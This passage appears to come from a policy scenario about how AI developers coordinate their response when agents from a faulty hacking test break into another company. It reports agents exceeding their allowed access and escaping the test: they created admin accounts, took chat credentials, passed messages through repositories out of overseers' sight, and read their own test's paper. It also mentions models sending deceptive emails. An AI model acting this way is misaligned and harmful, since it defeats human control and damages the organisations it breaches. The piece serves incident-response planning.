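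### Hour 1: the developers start searching

Before forwarding the message, the coordinator calls Quarry back on the number in its own directory. It also asks Quarry to put a random code on its website, which a hoaxer without access to the site could not do. The call is still necessary because the intruder might control the website.

By 11 p.m., all three developers have acknowledged the warning. Each stops the automatic deletion of its logs, checks whether the host names belong to its own machines, and compares the hashes with credentials on its test servers. A duty engineer who finds a test that contacted Quarry that evening can pause it without asking anyone.

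Then a man calls Birch, says he is Quarry's head of security and asks for Birch's logs to save time. Birch's engineer hangs up and calls Quarry's listed number, where nobody has heard of him. The plan forbids sending anything to an address a caller supplies. The hoaxer could be one of the agents, since models sent deceptive emails during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July.

### Hour 4: one developer finds a match

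At 2 a.m. on Saturday, the developers report their first results. Alder has found one of the three credentials on a test server. That credential had also been public on the internet, so Alder looks for more evidence. It compares the times of its agents' outgoing traffic with those in Quarry's log, and nearly all of them match to the second. Alder's duty engineer pauses the test and tells the coordinator that the agents are probably Alder's.

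Birch reports that it has found nothing so far, and Cedar reports that it has searched only half its logs. Under the plan, these are different answers, and neither shows that the company is unaffected. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* reports that the three incidents Anthropic found in July involved six test runs out of 141,006, so an early search can easily miss an incident.

Alder and Quarry now talk directly. Alder sends a list of every account and machine its agents used, because stopping the agents does not undo what they did. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Quarry also reports the break-in to the police and CISA, which it can do without Alder's permission because it is the victim.

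The list shows that the agents have a password for Quarry's internal chat system, where staff have been discussing the incident. In a real incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Quarry's staff switch to phones and a backup chat room with separate accounts, and revoke every credential anyone mentioned in the compromised chat system. They set up the backup room months ago, because an invitation sent through the compromised system could let the agents in too.

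### Hour 12: outsiders and the authorities

By 10 a.m., Alder has found the cause. A testing firm mistakenly gave the test machines internet access, and the same firm runs the test for Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. The firm decides on its own to suspend the test for all its clients, so the clients have not agreed on anything.

Cedar's engineer suggests that everyone stop all hacking tests until Monday. The duty engineers have no authority to agree, so they refer the suggestion to executives and lawyers, who see little benefit now that the faulty test has stopped. If Congress had passed the antitrust bill, the companies would have had to notify the Justice Department before any joint halt.

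Alder's head of safety briefs federal agencies, and its lawyers check which reporting deadlines might have started at 2 a.m., when Alder found the match. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that developers can brief agencies voluntarily and informally, including on preliminary findings, and warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. An early briefing can avoid that problem if Alder says clearly what it does not yet know.

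Dogwood has no contact desk and has signed no terms. The testing firm's contract requires it to warn every client, so Dogwood hears about the faulty test at the same time as the others. The coordinator then phones Dogwood's founder and offers Quarry's indicators if Dogwood accepts a one-page version of the terms by email. If the coordinator suspected Dogwood of being involved in the attack, it could withhold the indicators, but it would have to record its reasons so someone could review the decision later.

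### Hour 24: going public

Alder and Quarry plan to publish statements at 10 p.m. on Saturday. At 8 p.m., a reporter who has seen Quarry's first message asks Birch whether its agents were responsible. Birch replies with a prepared statement that it is helping with an investigation, and does not name Alder. Alder and Quarry publish two hours early instead of denying the story. The coordinator checks its record of who opened Quarry's message.

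A leak would have been more dangerous on Friday night, because agents that were still running could have found an article about Quarry's indicators and switched to other accounts. After OpenAI's agents reached the internet, some of them read the research paper and code behind the test they were taking.

The public statements cover what happened, which test has stopped, who is investigating and when the next update will come. Quarry separately tells affected customers which credentials to replace. In RAND's exercises, officials found that specific advice for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad warning or silence.

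Alder also gives an outside evaluator access to its evidence. The proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends this because the developer has the best evidence but also a strong incentive to reach a convenient conclusion. The evaluator can challenge Alder's explanation and recommend safeguards. An executive at Alder still decides what to do, and records the reasons and any disagreement.

### Hour 72: deciding whether to restart

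By 10 p.m. on Monday, Alder wants to resume testing. The testing firm has removed the internet access, but Alder must also show that its agents cannot get out another way. It uses a method that Anthropic now recommends to its testers, in which the model tries to escape under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment. If the model fails to escape, an executive who doesn't run the research team can approve the restart. Alder then tells the coordinator what it fixed.

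Alder, Birch and Cedar each resume the test without needing the others' approval, once they have finished searching their own logs and checked the repaired environment. If Alder is not ready on Monday night, it keeps the test paused and sets a time for the next decision.

Three days may not be enough to resolve an incident. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work using the family of models behind the Hugging Face break-in, but six days later OpenAI found and shut down another version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements. The plan should therefore set a deadline for deciding about a restart, not for restarting.

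On Monday, a Cedar salesperson tells a bank that Alder cannot control its agents, and quotes a detail from the confidential warning. The coordinator's records show who at Cedar opened the message. This breaks the terms Cedar signed, so Cedar has to correct the claim and pay Alder a sum fixed in those terms. The coordinator also restricts access at Cedar to two named security engineers. It does not expel Cedar, because Cedar would then get no warning the next time it shared a flaw with the other companies.
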